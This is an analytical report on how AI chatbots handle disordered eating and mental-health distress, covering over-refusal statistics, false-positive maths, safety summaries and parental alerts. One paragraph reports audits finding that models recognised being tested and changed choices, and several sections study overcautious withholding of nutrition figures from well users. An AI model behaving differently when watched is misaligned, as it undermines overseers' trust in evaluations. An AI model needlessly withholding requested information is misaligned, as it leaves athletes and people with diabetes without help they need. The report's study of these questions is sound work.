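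Fable 5.1 was less likely than Mythos 5 to give personalized figures unprompted when a user described bingeing or purging. When a user described restriction, it still tended to calculate them, mostly while trying to persuade the person to eat more. It was also less likely to promise that it would always be available or to present itself as a confidant, but it was more willing to comment on a user's health from a photo of their body. The reviewers found that the claude.ai system prompt reduced the calculations and mitigated the comments on photos.

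These descriptions are useful to developers, but they don't show how often problems occurred. Those rates matter because single-turn scores can be a poor guide to longer conversations. On suicide and self-harm, where Anthropic does score both, Fable 5.1 gave harmless replies to 99.3% of single prompts on the API but behaved appropriately throughout only 60% of conversations (plus or minus 14 points). On claude.ai the figures were 100% and 94%. The conversation test is stricter, since one bad reply can fail a whole conversation, but real users also have longer conversations.

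### Why the scores don't measure detection

Misreading 95.69% as Fable 5.1's sensitivity and its lack of refusals as a specificity of 100% would imply, by Bayes' rule, that every flag is correct, however rare eating disorders are.

But Anthropic decides whether a request is risky or benign and then scores the reply, regardless of who might have sent the request. The test involves no users and no flags. If someone with severe anorexia asked one of the benign questions and Claude answered with exact nutrition figures, the reply would count as a success on the over-refusal test.

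A safe reply doesn't show that Claude recognised a risk, either. A model that refused to give anybody a dangerously low calorie target would pass that part of the test even if it treated every user identically. A model can also respond to the signs of an eating disorder and still give a reply that specialists would discourage, as Opus 5 did when it calculated someone's body mass index to show them how ill they might be.

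The scores therefore don't provide either of the numbers needed to work out how many people Claude would wrongly suspect. They measure how often Claude gives dangerous help when somebody asks for it directly. For that purpose, it helps that the test doesn't depend on a diagnosis, because a safe answer protects an ill person whether or not Claude has identified them.

### What zero refusals can establish

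Fable 5.1 refused none of the benign prompts in either setting. Anthropic reports this as 0% with no margin of error, but the model could still refuse some benign prompts in actual use.

Suppose the true refusal rate is r and the test consists of n independent trials. The chance of seeing no refusals at all is (1 − r)^n. The upper 95% bound is the value of r at which this chance falls to 5%:

**(1 − r)^n = 0.05**

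Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − r) = ln(0.05), and ln(0.05) is almost exactly −3. When r is small, ln(1 − r) is close to −r, so r is about 3/n. This is the rule of three, which also gave the upper bound on missed cases in the review of 600 mental health conversations.

| Trials without a refusal | Highest plausible refusal rate | Refusals in ten million similar requests |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 300,000 |
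| 1,000 | 0.3% | 30,000 |
| 5,000 | 0.06% | 6,000 |

These values of n are illustrative, since Anthropic doesn't state the number of prompts in its disordered-eating test. Its election test used 300 benign prompts, which would give a ceiling of 1% if the model refused none of them. The published margins of error allow a rough guess at the size of the disordered-eating test. In the July card, Fable 5's over-refusal rate on claude.ai is 0.02% plus or minus 0.04 points. One refusal in about 5,000 trials would produce that result, if Anthropic used the standard formula for a 95% margin.

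Even 5,000 trials may contain much less information than the table implies. They could consist of about 70 questions, each translated into seven languages and asked ten times in each language. If Claude nearly always treats a given question the same way, the translations and repetitions add little, and the effective sample size is closer to 70. The upper bound on the share of questions that Claude would refuse is then about 4%.

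The rule also applies only to requests like those in the test. Anthropic chose questions that were sensitive but appropriate to answer, and many real messages are harder to classify. For example, someone with diabetes might ask for exact carbohydrate counts and mention being afraid to eat lunch. A test set with few such messages would underestimate refusals, which is another example of the spectrum effect.

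Independent tests haven't filled this gap. In August 2026, the research organisation Transluce published an evaluation that simulated more than 50,000 conversations with 77 versions of AI models, but it concentrated on suicidal thoughts, psychosis and mania. Transluce found that newer models handled users in obvious crisis much better than older ones did, but still sometimes struggled with less clear cases, such as fiction and roleplay about suicide.

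Claude may also behave differently when it recognises a test. In separate audits of model behaviour, Anthropic looked for signs inside the model that this recognition had influenced a substantive choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that Anthropic found such signs in 35% of transcripts for Mythos 5.1, which shares its underlying model with Fable 5.1, and in 43% for Mythos 5.2. The post criticises Anthropic for giving little or no estimate of how much this recognition changes the newer model's behaviour, or in which direction. The audits didn't concern eating, so it is unclear whether Claude would refuse real users more or less often than it does in the disordered eating tests.

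### The false positive without a refusal

The claude.ai system prompt instructs Claude to leave out exact numbers about food and dieting if it sees signs of disordered eating. It also instructs Claude to refer users to the National Alliance for Eating Disorders helpline instead of the National Eating Disorders Association's discontinued line.

This instruction has Claude detect the risk itself, without needing a separate program to flag the user, and the only threshold is how Claude interprets the word "signs". Following the instruction withholds numbers that someone who is ill might turn into a target, but if Claude applies it to someone who is well, that person gets a vaguer answer than they asked for.

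Anthropic's over-refusal rate wouldn't include that second outcome, because Claude has still engaged with the question. A runner who asks how much carbohydrate to eat before a race might get general advice about balanced meals. This is a small annoyance for the runner, but it matters more to someone with diabetes who needs a carbohydrate count to work out an insulin dose, or to a patient following a hospital's instructions after weight-loss surgery. Either of them could ask again and explain why they need the number, but they may not realise that Claude left it out because of something they wrote.

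A hypothetical example shows how large this group could be. Suppose that claude.ai users have ten million conversations about food and that 1% of them show real signs of disordered eating. If Claude applied the instruction with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95%, it would withhold figures in 90,000 conversations with real signs and 495,000 without them, and the over-refusal rate could still be 0%.

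The real number may be far lower, because Claude can read the whole conversation and many people explain their reasons without being asked. But the published scores aren't enough to tell. On disordered eating, the system prompt greatly reduces harmful replies to risky prompts and, for Fable 5.1, adds no refusals of benign ones. Across all 16 policy areas, the same model's over-refusal rate rises slightly on claude.ai, from 0% to 0.34%. Any downside of the system prompt on disordered eating would more likely be missing detail than refusals.

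Anthropic could measure this fairly easily by running benign questions that ask for a number, with and without the instruction, and counting how often the answer leaves out the number only when the instruction is present. Including questions from athletes, carers and people with diabetes would show which of these groups the instruction affects most.

In tests on suicide and self-harm, reviewers found Opus 5 more likely than Opus 4.8 to speculate about which mental illness might be behind a user's behaviour, although it added that it couldn't diagnose anyone. Anthropic then changed the system prompt to emphasise that Claude cannot diagnose mental health conditions. Users can more easily notice and dispute a mistaken guess when Claude states it than when Claude changes its answers without saying why.

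### The reported classifiers

The Wall Street Journal reported in 2026 that Claude also uses classifiers for disordered eating. A classifier is a separate program that scores text, so Anthropic could directly measure its sensitivity, specificity and threshold. The sections on disordered eating in the Opus 5 and Fable 5.1 cards don't mention such a classifier. Anthropic ran the tests in those sections without its additional production safeguards, so the test results wouldn't reflect a classifier's performance.

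Anthropic publishes more about its cybersecurity classifiers. The Fable 5.1 card reports their recall on harmful examples, which reached the top of the scale. Anthropic also looked for false positives by sampling real cybersecurity traffic, using a language model to pick out the purely defensive sessions, and comparing how often each model's classifiers blocked them. Fable 5.1's classifiers blocked significantly fewer of these sessions than Fable 5's but more than Opus 5's.

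At the launch of Fable 5 in June, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) also reported that safeguards in areas such as cybersecurity triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average and sometimes caught harmless requests. An overall flag rate for disordered eating would be informative even on its own. If a classifier flagged 5% of users and 1% had an eating disorder, at most 20% of its flags could be correct, and only if it caught everyone who was ill.

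The rest of the cybersecurity method would be harder to copy. A reader can often tell from a transcript whether a programmer is fixing a security flaw or exploiting it, but can't tell from a transcript about food whether the user is ill. Anthropic would need clinical interviews for that, including some with users the classifier never flagged.

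## OpenAI's counts of rare distress in ChatGPT

Anthropic's scores describe Claude's replies, but they don't show how many Claude users may be ill. In October 2025, OpenAI estimated how many people show signs of three kinds of serious distress in ChatGPT each week. Eating disorders were not among them, but anyone trying to count users with signs of an eating disorder would face the same difficulties.

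### The three estimates

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) accompanied an update to GPT-5, then ChatGPT's default model. It gives each estimate as a share of the users active in a given week and as a share of messages. ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users at the time, according to the Australian Psychological Society's *ChatGPT sees one million users in mental distress*. Gizmodo's *OpenAI data shows hundreds of thousands of users display signs* puts its traffic at about 18 billion messages a week. Those totals turn the percentages into people and messages:

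| Signs of | Weekly users | People | Messages | Messages a week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 0.01% | 1.8 million |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.05% | 9 million |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.03% | 5.4 million |

In the suicide row, the user figure covers only explicit signs of possible planning or intent, while the message figure also includes implicit signs and suicidal thoughts. The three groups of people overlap, so the total number of people is between 1.2 million and 3 million.

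For psychosis and mania, the rate per user is seven times the rate per message. Dividing the number of concerning messages by the number of people who sent them gives about three per person that week, though the figure could be between two and five because "0.01%" is rounded. The average user sent about 22 messages in total.

A weekly figure also doesn't measure how many people are affected over a longer period. The monthly total for signs of psychosis or mania could be anywhere from 560,000, if the same people showed them every week, to over two million, if different people did each week.

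OpenAI does not know of a diagnosis for any of these people. Gizmodo converted the figure to "1.8 million messages of psychosis or mania", omitting OpenAI's qualification that the signs were only possible ones. OpenAI's count also leaves out anyone with a psychotic illness who used ChatGPT that week only for homework or recipes.

The definition of a case can change a count more than any improvement in the detector. In a study summarised by epocrates, a medical reference service, researchers ran one classifier over 620,699 publicly available ChatGPT conversations. They counted 0.21% as related to mental health when the definition required a real person seeking help with a psychological problem, and 4.90% when any mental health content was enough. In *Barriers to understanding how many people use AI for mental health support*, Bodner, Lim and colleagues (2026) found reports that between 3%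 and 70% of AI users turn to it for that purpose, and attributed much of the uncertainty to inconsistent data and definitions. A count of conversations about eating disorders would also depend on whether it included psychology students and worried parents.

OpenAI doesn't appear to have published a figure for eating disorders since. Its February update, *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026), has no new prevalence estimates. In August, OpenAI's *ChatGPT for Teens* announced that parents would get notifications related to eating disorders, so the company must have some way of flagging the risk. OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026), from September, presents a test of how models reply in realistic mental health conversations, not a count of users. The company's first report on teenage users followed in October, and the findings in Geo News' *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT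 for under 15 minutes a day* (2026) are about time spent.

Signs of eating disorders would probably be rare in ChatGPT conversations as well. If 1% of weekly users had an eating disorder and one in ten of them showed a recognisable sign in a given week, 0.1% of weekly users would show one, which is between OpenAI's figures for psychosis and suicide.

### The footnote on precision and recall

OpenAI explains in a footnote that it has to trade precision against recall, and that to get useful recall "we have to tolerate some false positives". It compares the problem to testing for a disease that affects one person in 10,000, where even a very accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. If such a test had 99% sensitivity and 99% specificity, only about 1% of the people it flagged would have the disease.

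When OpenAI only estimates how common a type of distress is, a false flag doesn't directly harm the user, and statisticians can subtract the expected number of false flags from the total. But this correction doesn't identify which flags are false, so it doesn't help someone whom ChatGPT wrongly switches to another model or whose parents get a mistaken alert.

Human review could remove some false flags, but reading all nine million messages in the suicide category within a week would take about 4,300 reviewers, each reading one message a minute for 35 hours. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny team at OpenAI that cannot keep up.

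OpenAI gives no values for precision or recall and doesn't say whether its percentages are raw flag rates or corrected ones. Both omissions matter a great deal at rates this low. Steven Adler, who had led safety research projects at OpenAI, had already called on AI companies to disclose more, according to Santa Clara University's *About chatbot psychosis*.

### From a flag rate to a prevalence estimate

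Rogan and Gladen published the standard correction in 1978, and researchers now use it on the output of AI judges. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it from the same two sources of flags as Bayes' rule. If t is the true rate, correct flags make up Se × t of all users and false flags make up (1 − Sp) × (1 − t). Together they are the flag rate:

flag rate = Se × t + (1 − Sp) × (1 − t)

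Collecting the terms in t gives

flag rate = (Se + Sp − 1) × t + (1 − Sp)

and solving for t gives the Rogan–Gladen estimate:

**true rate = (flag rate + Sp − 1) / (Se + Sp − 1)**

The numerator is the share of users flagged minus the false positive rate, which is the share of unaffected users the detector flags. The denominator is the share of affected users it flags minus the same false positive rate.

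Suppose OpenAI's 0.15% figure for suicidal planning were a raw flag rate and the detector's sensitivity were 80%. The values in this table are illustrative, since OpenAI hasn't published the real ones.

| Specificity | True rate | People, of 800 million | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.188% | 1.5 million | 100% |
| 99.99% | 0.175% | 1.4 million | 93% |
| 99.95% | 0.125% | 1 million | 67% |
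| 99.9% | 0.063% | 500,000 | 33% |
| 99.85% | 0% | 0 | 0% |

Lowering the assumed specificity by 0.15 percentage points reduces the estimate from 1.5 million people to none. Sensitivity has a smaller effect. With specificity at 99.9%, halving sensitivity from 80% to 40% doubles the estimate to 0.125%.

Below a specificity of 99.85%, the formula gives a negative prevalence, which *A Priori Determination of the Pretest Probability* (2024) calls meaningless. Researchers often replace it with zero. The zero shows that false positives could account for every flag, or that the specificity estimate is too low. It doesn't show that nobody is affected.

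To use the correction, a company has to measure its detector on examples with known answers. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), a study of AI-written peer review, GPT-5.4 judged whether pairs of comments were similar. On 164 pairs labelled by people, it correctly identified 61 of 70 similar pairs (a sensitivity of 87.1%) and 91 of 94 dissimilar ones (a specificity of 96.8%). Because the model wrongly called 3.2% of dissimilar pairs similar, the researchers set the estimated share of similar pairs to zero whenever the model called fewer than 3.2% of pairs similar.

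A false positive rate of 3.2% is good enough for detecting something common, but it is far too high for ChatGPT, where it would be about 20 times the flag rate of 0.15%. The 3.2% is also uncertain, since three errors in 94 are consistent with anything from about 0.7% to 9%. OpenAI would need about 61,000 conversations or users known to be non-cases to measure a false positive rate of 0.1% to within 0.025 percentage points. The labels would also have to be almost perfect. If reviewers mistook 1% of harmless conversations for real cases, their mistakes would outnumber the flags by more than six to one.

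Sensitivity and specificity also have to be measured in the same unit as the flag rate. *Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of an AI judge that monitors transaction agents, illustrates the correction with a sensitivity of about 20%. It warns that this figure describes types of defect, while the formula needs the judge's sensitivity for each turn of a conversation. OpenAI would likewise need sensitivity and specificity per user, not per message, to correct the 0.15%.

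*Catching One in Five* also shows that a low flag rate is weak evidence that problems are rare. The judge reported no defects in one set of conversations, but that result was uninformative because the judge misses most defects. An eating disorder detector could likewise raise few flags because it misses most cases.

When a detector barely distinguishes cases from non-cases, the formula's denominator (sensitivity + specificity − 1) is close to zero. According to *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026), a small denominator makes the estimate unstable. With a sensitivity of 30% and a specificity of 80%, the denominator is 0.1, so an error of one percentage point in the flag rate moves the estimate by ten percentage points.

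The correction also assumes that the detector is equally accurate on everything it examines, but ChatGPT's users write in many languages and their habits change. If a popular novel about psychosis led thousands of students to ask for help with essays on it, the flag rate might rise even if the number of ill users stayed the same. OpenAI warns that its estimates may change significantly as its definitions, methods and users change, so later figures may not be comparable with earlier ones.

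### What the clinicians agreed on

OpenAI recruited more than 170 psychiatrists, psychologists and primary care doctors to help with the update. Some of them compared over 1,800 replies from the new GPT-5 and earlier models, and they agreed with one another 71% to 77% of the time on whether a reply was desirable.

The clinicians were judging ChatGPT's replies, so their judgments aren't evidence that three-quarters of the flags were correct. Two psychiatrists can agree that a reply to a frightened user was kind and sensible and still disagree about whether the user was psychotic. External experts reviewed OpenAI's definitions of risk, which makes the categories more credible, but OpenAI doesn't report how often clinicians agreed that a particular conversation met those definitions.

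Agreement of 71% to 77% is modest even as a measure of replies, because two people choosing between "desirable" and "undesirable" will often agree by chance. If each clinician called half the replies desirable, they would agree 50% of the time by chance, and the midpoint of the range, 74%, would be about halfway from there to perfect agreement. If each called 80% desirable, they would agree 68% of the time by chance, and 74% would be less than a fifth of the way. OpenAI describes the reliability as "fair".

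Agreement about who is ill might be higher or lower. If it were similar, labels based on reading transcripts would not be good enough to distinguish a specificity of 99.9% from 99.85%. Interviews would give OpenAI a better reference standard, at least for the users who agreed to take part.

### Hard test sets and ordinary traffic

Because real conversations about psychosis or suicide are so rare, OpenAI also tests its models on more than 1,000 difficult conversations in each area. Automated graders compared the updated GPT-5 with the August version, while clinicians used a separate measure to compare the updated GPT-5 with the older GPT-4o.

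| Area | Acceptable replies, August GPT-5 | Acceptable replies, updated GPT-5 | Clinicians: fall in undesired replies since GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and similar | 27% | 92% | 39% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 77% | 91% | 52% |
| Emotional reliance | 50% | 97% | 42% |

The automated scores improved much more in two of the areas than the clinicians' ratings did, though the two comparisons started from different models, which may explain part of the gap.

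OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) explains that the company built these tests around cases that its existing models were handling badly. The old model scored low largely because of this selection, so its 73% failure rate doesn't show how often ChatGPT mishandled conversations with people in psychosis. OpenAI warns in both publications that the error rates don't represent ordinary traffic.

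In a hypothetical example, an old model gives a bad reply in 1,000 of 100,000 conversations, and its developer turns those 1,000 into a test. A new model passes 900 of them but gives a bad reply in 200 of the other 99,000, which the old model had handled well. The new model's failure rate is 10% on the test and 0.3% across all 100,000 conversations. It fails 70% less often than the old model overall, while the test alone would suggest 90%.

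Hard cases distort a detector's measured accuracy in the same way. Suppose a company tests an eating disorder detector on athletes' food diaries and novelists' drafts, and it wrongly flags 20% of them. If such texts make up 1% of harmless conversations and the detector wrongly flags 0.01% of the rest, its false positive rate across all harmless conversations is about 0.21%. Its specificity would be 80% on the test and 99.8% in use. The first SCOFF study had the opposite problem. It tested the questionnaire on clear cases and healthy volunteers, which made it look too accurate. A company can correct for either problem if it knows how common each kind of conversation is and weights the results accordingly.

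Transluce also designed many of its 157 simulated users as difficult edge cases. It found that the newest models reinforced delusions or mania in roughly 2% to 36% of conversations, depending on the model. These rates are useful for comparing models, but they don't measure the risk that an ordinary user faces. Transluce has released a dataset on how real people discuss mental health with ChatGPT and Claude, which might help researchers weight tests more realistically.

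OpenAI estimates from real traffic that unsatisfactory replies fell by about 65% for severe mental health symptoms and for suicide and self-harm, and by about 80% for emotional reliance. It doesn't give the starting rates, so a 65% fall could be from 10% to 3.5% or from 1% to 0.35%. If its systems miss people who express distress indirectly, the estimates also exclude the replies to those people.

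This would be a serious weakness for eating disorders. Axios' *AI chatbots struggle with subtle mental health cues* (2026) reports on tests by the company Mpathic, in which chatbots generally handled explicit suicide risk better than less obvious signs. They did worse on eating disorders, where some cues resembled dieting, discipline or fitness.

### Safety summaries across conversations

In May 2026 OpenAI announced that ChatGPT could take account of warning signs from earlier conversations. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) explains that a request can look harmless on its own but worrying alongside what the same person wrote before.

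A model trained for safety reasoning writes a short factual note, called a safety summary, about the earlier conversation. ChatGPT keeps the summary for a limited time and uses it only when it is relevant to a serious safety concern. ChatGPT may then respond more cautiously, withhold details or try to calm the situation. Mental health experts advised on when to create a summary and how long it should stay relevant. OpenAI intends the summaries to be separate from the general memory that personalises ChatGPT's answers.

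OpenAI tested changes to its training and policy on difficult simulated cases. Within a single long conversation, the changes improved safe responses by 50% for suicide and self-harm and by 16% for harm to others. Across several conversations, with GPT-5.5 Instant, the improvements were 39% and 52%. OpenAI gives no starting scores. If "50%" is a relative gain, it could mean that safe responses rose from 40% to 60% or from 60% to 90%, which would leave a failure rate of 40% or 10%.

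In more than 4,000 evaluations, the summaries scored an average of 4.93 out of 5 for relevance to safety and 4.34 for factual accuracy. The accuracy score is more worrying, because a mistake in a summary can affect later conversations. The average doesn't show whether most summaries had a trivial error or a few were badly wrong.

OpenAI also checked ordinary conversations and found no meaningful preference between replies with and without the summaries. This suggests the summaries didn't harm general quality, but it's a weak test for false positives, because an average would barely change if one conversation in 1,000 became needlessly cautious.

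The system covers only suicide, self-harm and harm to others. OpenAI mentions biology and cybersecurity as possible extensions, but not eating disorders.

### What longer memory could do for eating disorders

This kind of memory could help detect eating disorders. Someone may ask about a diet in March, mention avoiding a friend's dinner in April and describe feeling guilty about lunch in May. A detector that assesses each conversation separately could reasonably flag none of them.

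ChatGPT's alerts to parents may already depend on a user's conversation history. Common Sense Media, a US non-profit, received alerts only on test accounts with weeks of sensitive conversations, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI首份青少年报告* (2026), a Chinese news report based on Reuters. OpenAI replied that alerts can take hours to activate after parents link an account, which could also explain why the newer accounts produced none.

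Suppose 1% of a million users have an eating disorder. Each week, 40% of them and 4% of other users write something that looks like a sign of one. A detector with no memory uses only one week of a user's messages, while a detector with memory flags a user only after the sign has appeared in at least three weeks out of ten.

| Detector | Ill and flagged | Well and flagged | Share of flags that are correct |
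|---|---|---|---|
| One week, no memory | 4,000 | 39,600 | 9% |
| Memory, signs spread evenly among well users | 8,330 | 6,150 | 58% |
| Memory, signs concentrated in a tenth of well users | 8,330 | 82,440 | 9% |
| Same, but the detector also remembers innocent reasons | 6,660 | 16,490 | 29% |

In the second row, memory reduces both kinds of error. The third row shows the extreme case of clustering, in which all the misleading signs come from a tenth of well users, who show them as often as ill people do. Memory still doubles the number of ill people found, but it also doubles the number of well people flagged, so the flags are no more reliable than before.

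The last row assumes that the detector also stores mentions of a race or a diabetes diagnosis and stops flagging anyone who has made one. This removes 80% of the false flags, but it also mistakenly clears 20% of the people who are ill, so the detector misses some athletes and diabetics with eating disorders.

A summary written only to record danger might leave out harmless reasons for a user's eating habits. For example, "skips lunch and counts carbohydrates" accurately describes many people with diabetes, but it looks like a symptom of an eating disorder if the summary doesn't mention the diabetes. To reduce false positives, a chatbot's memory would have to include evidence against an eating disorder as well as evidence for it.

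The other difficulty is how long to keep notes. If ChatGPT kept them for only a few weeks, its note of the March diet would be deleted by May, and it would miss many slow-developing cases. Keeping notes for a year would catch more of them, but it would also preserve old mistakes, continue to treat some people as ill after they had recovered, and require OpenAI to hold a longer record of guesses about people's health. Suicide risk can rise within hours, so the retention period that suits OpenAI's present system is probably too short for an eating disorder.

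## Alerts to parents and trusted contacts

A wrong guess about a user's health does more harm if someone the user knows hears about it. ChatGPT has been able to alert parents to a teenager's possible self-harm since September 2025, and in August 2026 OpenAI added alerts related to eating disorders. A separate feature, Trusted Contact, lets adults choose someone for ChatGPT to notify, but only about suicide risk.

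### How an alert reaches a parent

OpenAI's help page *Managing parental controls in ChatGPT* describes the current system. A parent and a teenager first link their accounts. Either can invite the other, who has to accept. Either can also unlink the accounts later, but the parent gets a notice if the teenager does. Alerts are on by default but may not work for the first few hours.

Software then scans the teenager's conversations for signs of potential harm. When it finds some, a small team of specially trained people reviews the situation, as OpenAI's *Introducing parental controls* (2025) explains. The reviewers approve an alert about eating if they see behaviour that may be associated with disordered eating and "could signal a health concern". Only ordinary chats can lead to these alerts, not anything the teenager writes in ChatGPT's Work or Codex tools.

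The parent gets an email, text message or push notification that names the type of concern and may suggest sources of support. The alert includes no part of the conversation, and OpenAI's support staff can't supply a transcript.

OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) announced these alerts as "related to eating disorders", while the help page refers to disordered eating, which is several times as common. The wording affects which alerts count as errors. An alert about a teenager who diets in a harmful way but doesn't have an eating disorder would be correct under the help page's wording and a false positive under the narrower one. Parents who read an alert as a diagnosis will therefore be wrong more often than the reviewers are.

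OpenAI warns that the alerts are not real-time monitoring. MindSite News' *OpenAI launches parental safety controls for ChatGPT after a teen's death* reported when the alerts launched in 2025 that parents could expect them hours after a worrying conversation.

### Trusted Contact

OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes the alerts for adult users, which launched in May. The user nominates one other adult, who has a week to accept. If software detects talk of self-harm that suggests serious danger, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify the contact and offers ways to start a conversation with them first. Trained reviewers then assess the case, which OpenAI aims to do within an hour. If they share the concern, the contact gets a short message with the general reason and no details of the chat.

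The launch post refers to self-harm, but a later help page, OpenAI's *Trusted contacts in ChatGPT*, limits the trigger to suicide. So an adult who is dangerously ill with anorexia but never mentions suicide would not set off an alert, however clear the other signs were.

Trusted Contact handles false positives better than the parental system in some respects. Users choose the recipient and get a warning before any message is sent, so a novelist flagged by mistake who sees it can phone the friend and explain first. The help page on parental alerts doesn't describe any advance warning to the teenager. Trusted Contact's sample message also says that OpenAI's systems may have misinterpreted the conversation.

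### Missing error rates

OpenAI doesn't publish the sensitivity or precision of either kind of alert. It acknowledges that it "might sometimes raise an alarm when there isn't real danger", but doesn't say how often. In August, the Youth AI Safety Institute's *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens* listed other unknowns, including how many families had linked accounts, how long alerts took to arrive and how often the system failed to send one. The institute is part of Common Sense Media and gets some of its funding from companies whose products it tests.

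The best outside evidence on these alerts comes from tests in the Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, published in October 2026. Testers set up more than a dozen new teenage accounts linked to parents and played four teenagers in crisis, two of whom had an eating disorder. The conversations lasted from under five minutes to an hour, and all contained explicit disclosures, but no alerts arrived.

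OpenAI told the institute that accounts must be linked for about three hours before alerts work. A spokesperson thought most of the tests had probably ended before then, according to 凤凰网. The institute found that some accounts had been linked long enough and others had not, but it doesn't say how many. If six accounts had been ready and none produced an alert, that would still be consistent with a system that sends alerts in up to 39% of such cases. The result is bad for a safety feature, but it doesn't show that new accounts never produce alerts.

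Longer tests produced four alerts in total:

- Before the August launch, testers sent 990 prompts from one account over several weeks. Psychiatrists had judged 541 of them serious enough to warrant a crisis resource. Two alerts arrived, one three hours after the first crisis-level disclosure and the other three days after it.
- After the launch, testers sent 450 prompts from another account, 251 of them serious. Two alerts arrived, one about suicide or self-harm and one about disordered eating, each within an hour of testing on that topic.

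Sensitivity should be measured per teenager, not per prompt, because one alert may be enough for a parent to act. Two alerts for 251 serious prompts therefore don't amount to a sensitivity of 0.8%, and the second test included only one teenager. The Youth AI Safety Institute concludes that alerts depend more on a long history of sensitive conversations than on how serious a disclosure is. That may be true, but the accounts that produced alerts were also paid and had older links, while the new accounts were free.

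The tests don't give a false alarm rate, because alerts came only from accounts whose users had disclosed crises that sounded real. Measuring that rate would require accounts whose users write about food for ordinary reasons.

Human review should remove some false alarms, but how many depends on the reviewers. Suppose a million teenagers have linked accounts, 2% have an eating disorder, and the software has a sensitivity of 60% and a specificity of 97%. Suppose also that the reviewers approve 90% of the correct flags.

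| Stage | Ill teenagers | Well teenagers | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged by software | 12,000 | 29,400 | 29% |
| Alerts, if reviewers approve 15% of false flags | 10,800 | 4,410 | 71% |
| Alerts, if reviewers approve 50% of false flags | 10,800 | 14,700 | 42% |

The reviewers in the last row may accept a convincing false positive even if they are careful, because they have the same text as the software and can't interview the teenager.

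Parents may also be too reassured when they get no alert. With the better reviewers, a teenager whose parents get no alert still has a 0.9% chance of having an eating disorder, compared with 2% for all teenagers in the example.

### From a banner to an emergency call

Alerting a parent or trusted contact is one of several ways a company can respond to a flag. A false positive generally does more harm when the response involves more people and is harder to reverse.

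| Action | Someone rightly flagged | Someone wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Helpline banner | Sees where to get help | Ignores it, and may ignore the next one |
| Switch to another model | Gets more careful answers | Notices an unexplained change in tone |
| Withheld information | Doesn't get a number that could become a target | Loses advice that may matter for their health |
| Message to a parent or friend | May get help from someone who can arrange care | Has to persuade a worried person that nothing is wrong |
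| Call to emergency services | May survive a medical crisis | Faces police or paramedics for no reason |

Anthropic shows a helpline banner on claude.ai when a classifier detects possible suicidal thoughts. The classifier also flags fiction centred on suicide or self-harm, so a novelist writing about either will see the banner too. This is a false positive if the classifier is meant to detect people at risk, but not if it is meant to detect the topic. Flagging fiction makes sense for a banner, since some people describe their own thoughts through a character and a novelist who sees the banner can keep writing. Flagging fiction would be a poor rule for alerting the novelist's parents. Anthropic's description of the banner mentions suicide and self-harm but not eating disorders.

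Even a mild action, such as suggesting a helpline, becomes less useful if it happens too often. In the institute's tests, psychiatrists judged that none of 30 prompts about attention deficit hyperactivity disorder needed a crisis resource, but ChatGPT suggested a helpline, professional or other medical resource in 27 of its replies. The institute worries that teenagers will stop reading such suggestions before they need one.

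ChatGPT can also change models during a conversation. Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025) reports that OpenAI had begun sending some conversations with signs of acute distress to models that reason longer before answering. In a statement reposted by Willison (2025), Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said that the switch was temporary and applied to one message at a time, and that ChatGPT would name the model if asked. OpenAI's *Keeping Users Safe in the Age of AI* (2025) says that by October ChatGPT was using the faster GPT-5 Instant for these messages when the user hadn't chosen a reasoning model.

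A mistaken switch does little harm and can end with the next message. But some users clearly minded, since Turley was responding to strong reactions from people who used GPT-4o, an older model. Users who don't ask may never learn why the replies changed.

Withholding information can be the right response to an ill teenager. In one of the institute's tests, ChatGPT refused to give a 13-year-old a minimum calorie figure, recognised signs of physical danger and urged the child to tell her mother and see a paediatrician. The same refusal would deprive a young athlete or a teenager with diabetes of useful nutrition advice. A follow-up question could often distinguish these cases, but the share of ChatGPT's replies to serious prompts that contained a question fell from nearly all before the August launch to only 13% afterwards.

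A false alert to a parent is hard to correct. The parent can't read the conversation, and the alerts in the institute's tests didn't show when it took place, so the teenager's word may be the only evidence that the alert was wrong. People with eating disorders often deny being ill, so the parent may take a truthful denial as a sign of the disorder.

A correct alert can also do harm. One of the institute's invented teenagers was a suicidal 14-year-old who wrote that her abusive father, whom she lived with, would hurt her if ChatGPT contacted him. Most parents aren't abusive, but a short alert can't account for how the recipient will respond.

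In 2025 OpenAI was also working out when to contact police or other emergency services in self-harm cases, for example if it detected an imminent threat to life and couldn't reach a parent. For an eating disorder, the strongest case for such a call would be an acute medical emergency, and a suspicion based on months of remarks about food wouldn't justify one.

### Evidence on the harm of a wrong label

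A wrong label could cause stigma, anxiety and arguments at home, and could make someone trust the chatbot less or hide more. Feltner and colleagues found no studies of the harms of eating disorder screening. The USPSTF judged those harms to be small, but it was assessing screening and treatment by clinicians.

The closest evidence on eating disorders comes from research, cited by Winecoff and Klyman, on social media users who had their recovery posts removed by moderators. It shows that a mistaken intervention can hurt, but not how often.

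Research on suicide gives some reassurance that asking about a risk doesn't increase it. OpenAI's *Being someone's trusted contact* tells recipients that asking people whether they are suicidal doesn't increase suicidal thoughts or behaviour. It names no study, but a trial by Gould, Marrocco and colleagues (2005), *Evaluating Iatrogenic Risk of Youth Suicide Screening Programs*, supports the claim. The researchers randomly assigned 2,342 high school students to surveys with or without questions about suicide. Afterwards, 4.7% of those asked and 3.9% of the others reported suicidal thoughts, a difference that could be due to chance. Those asked weren't more distressed either.

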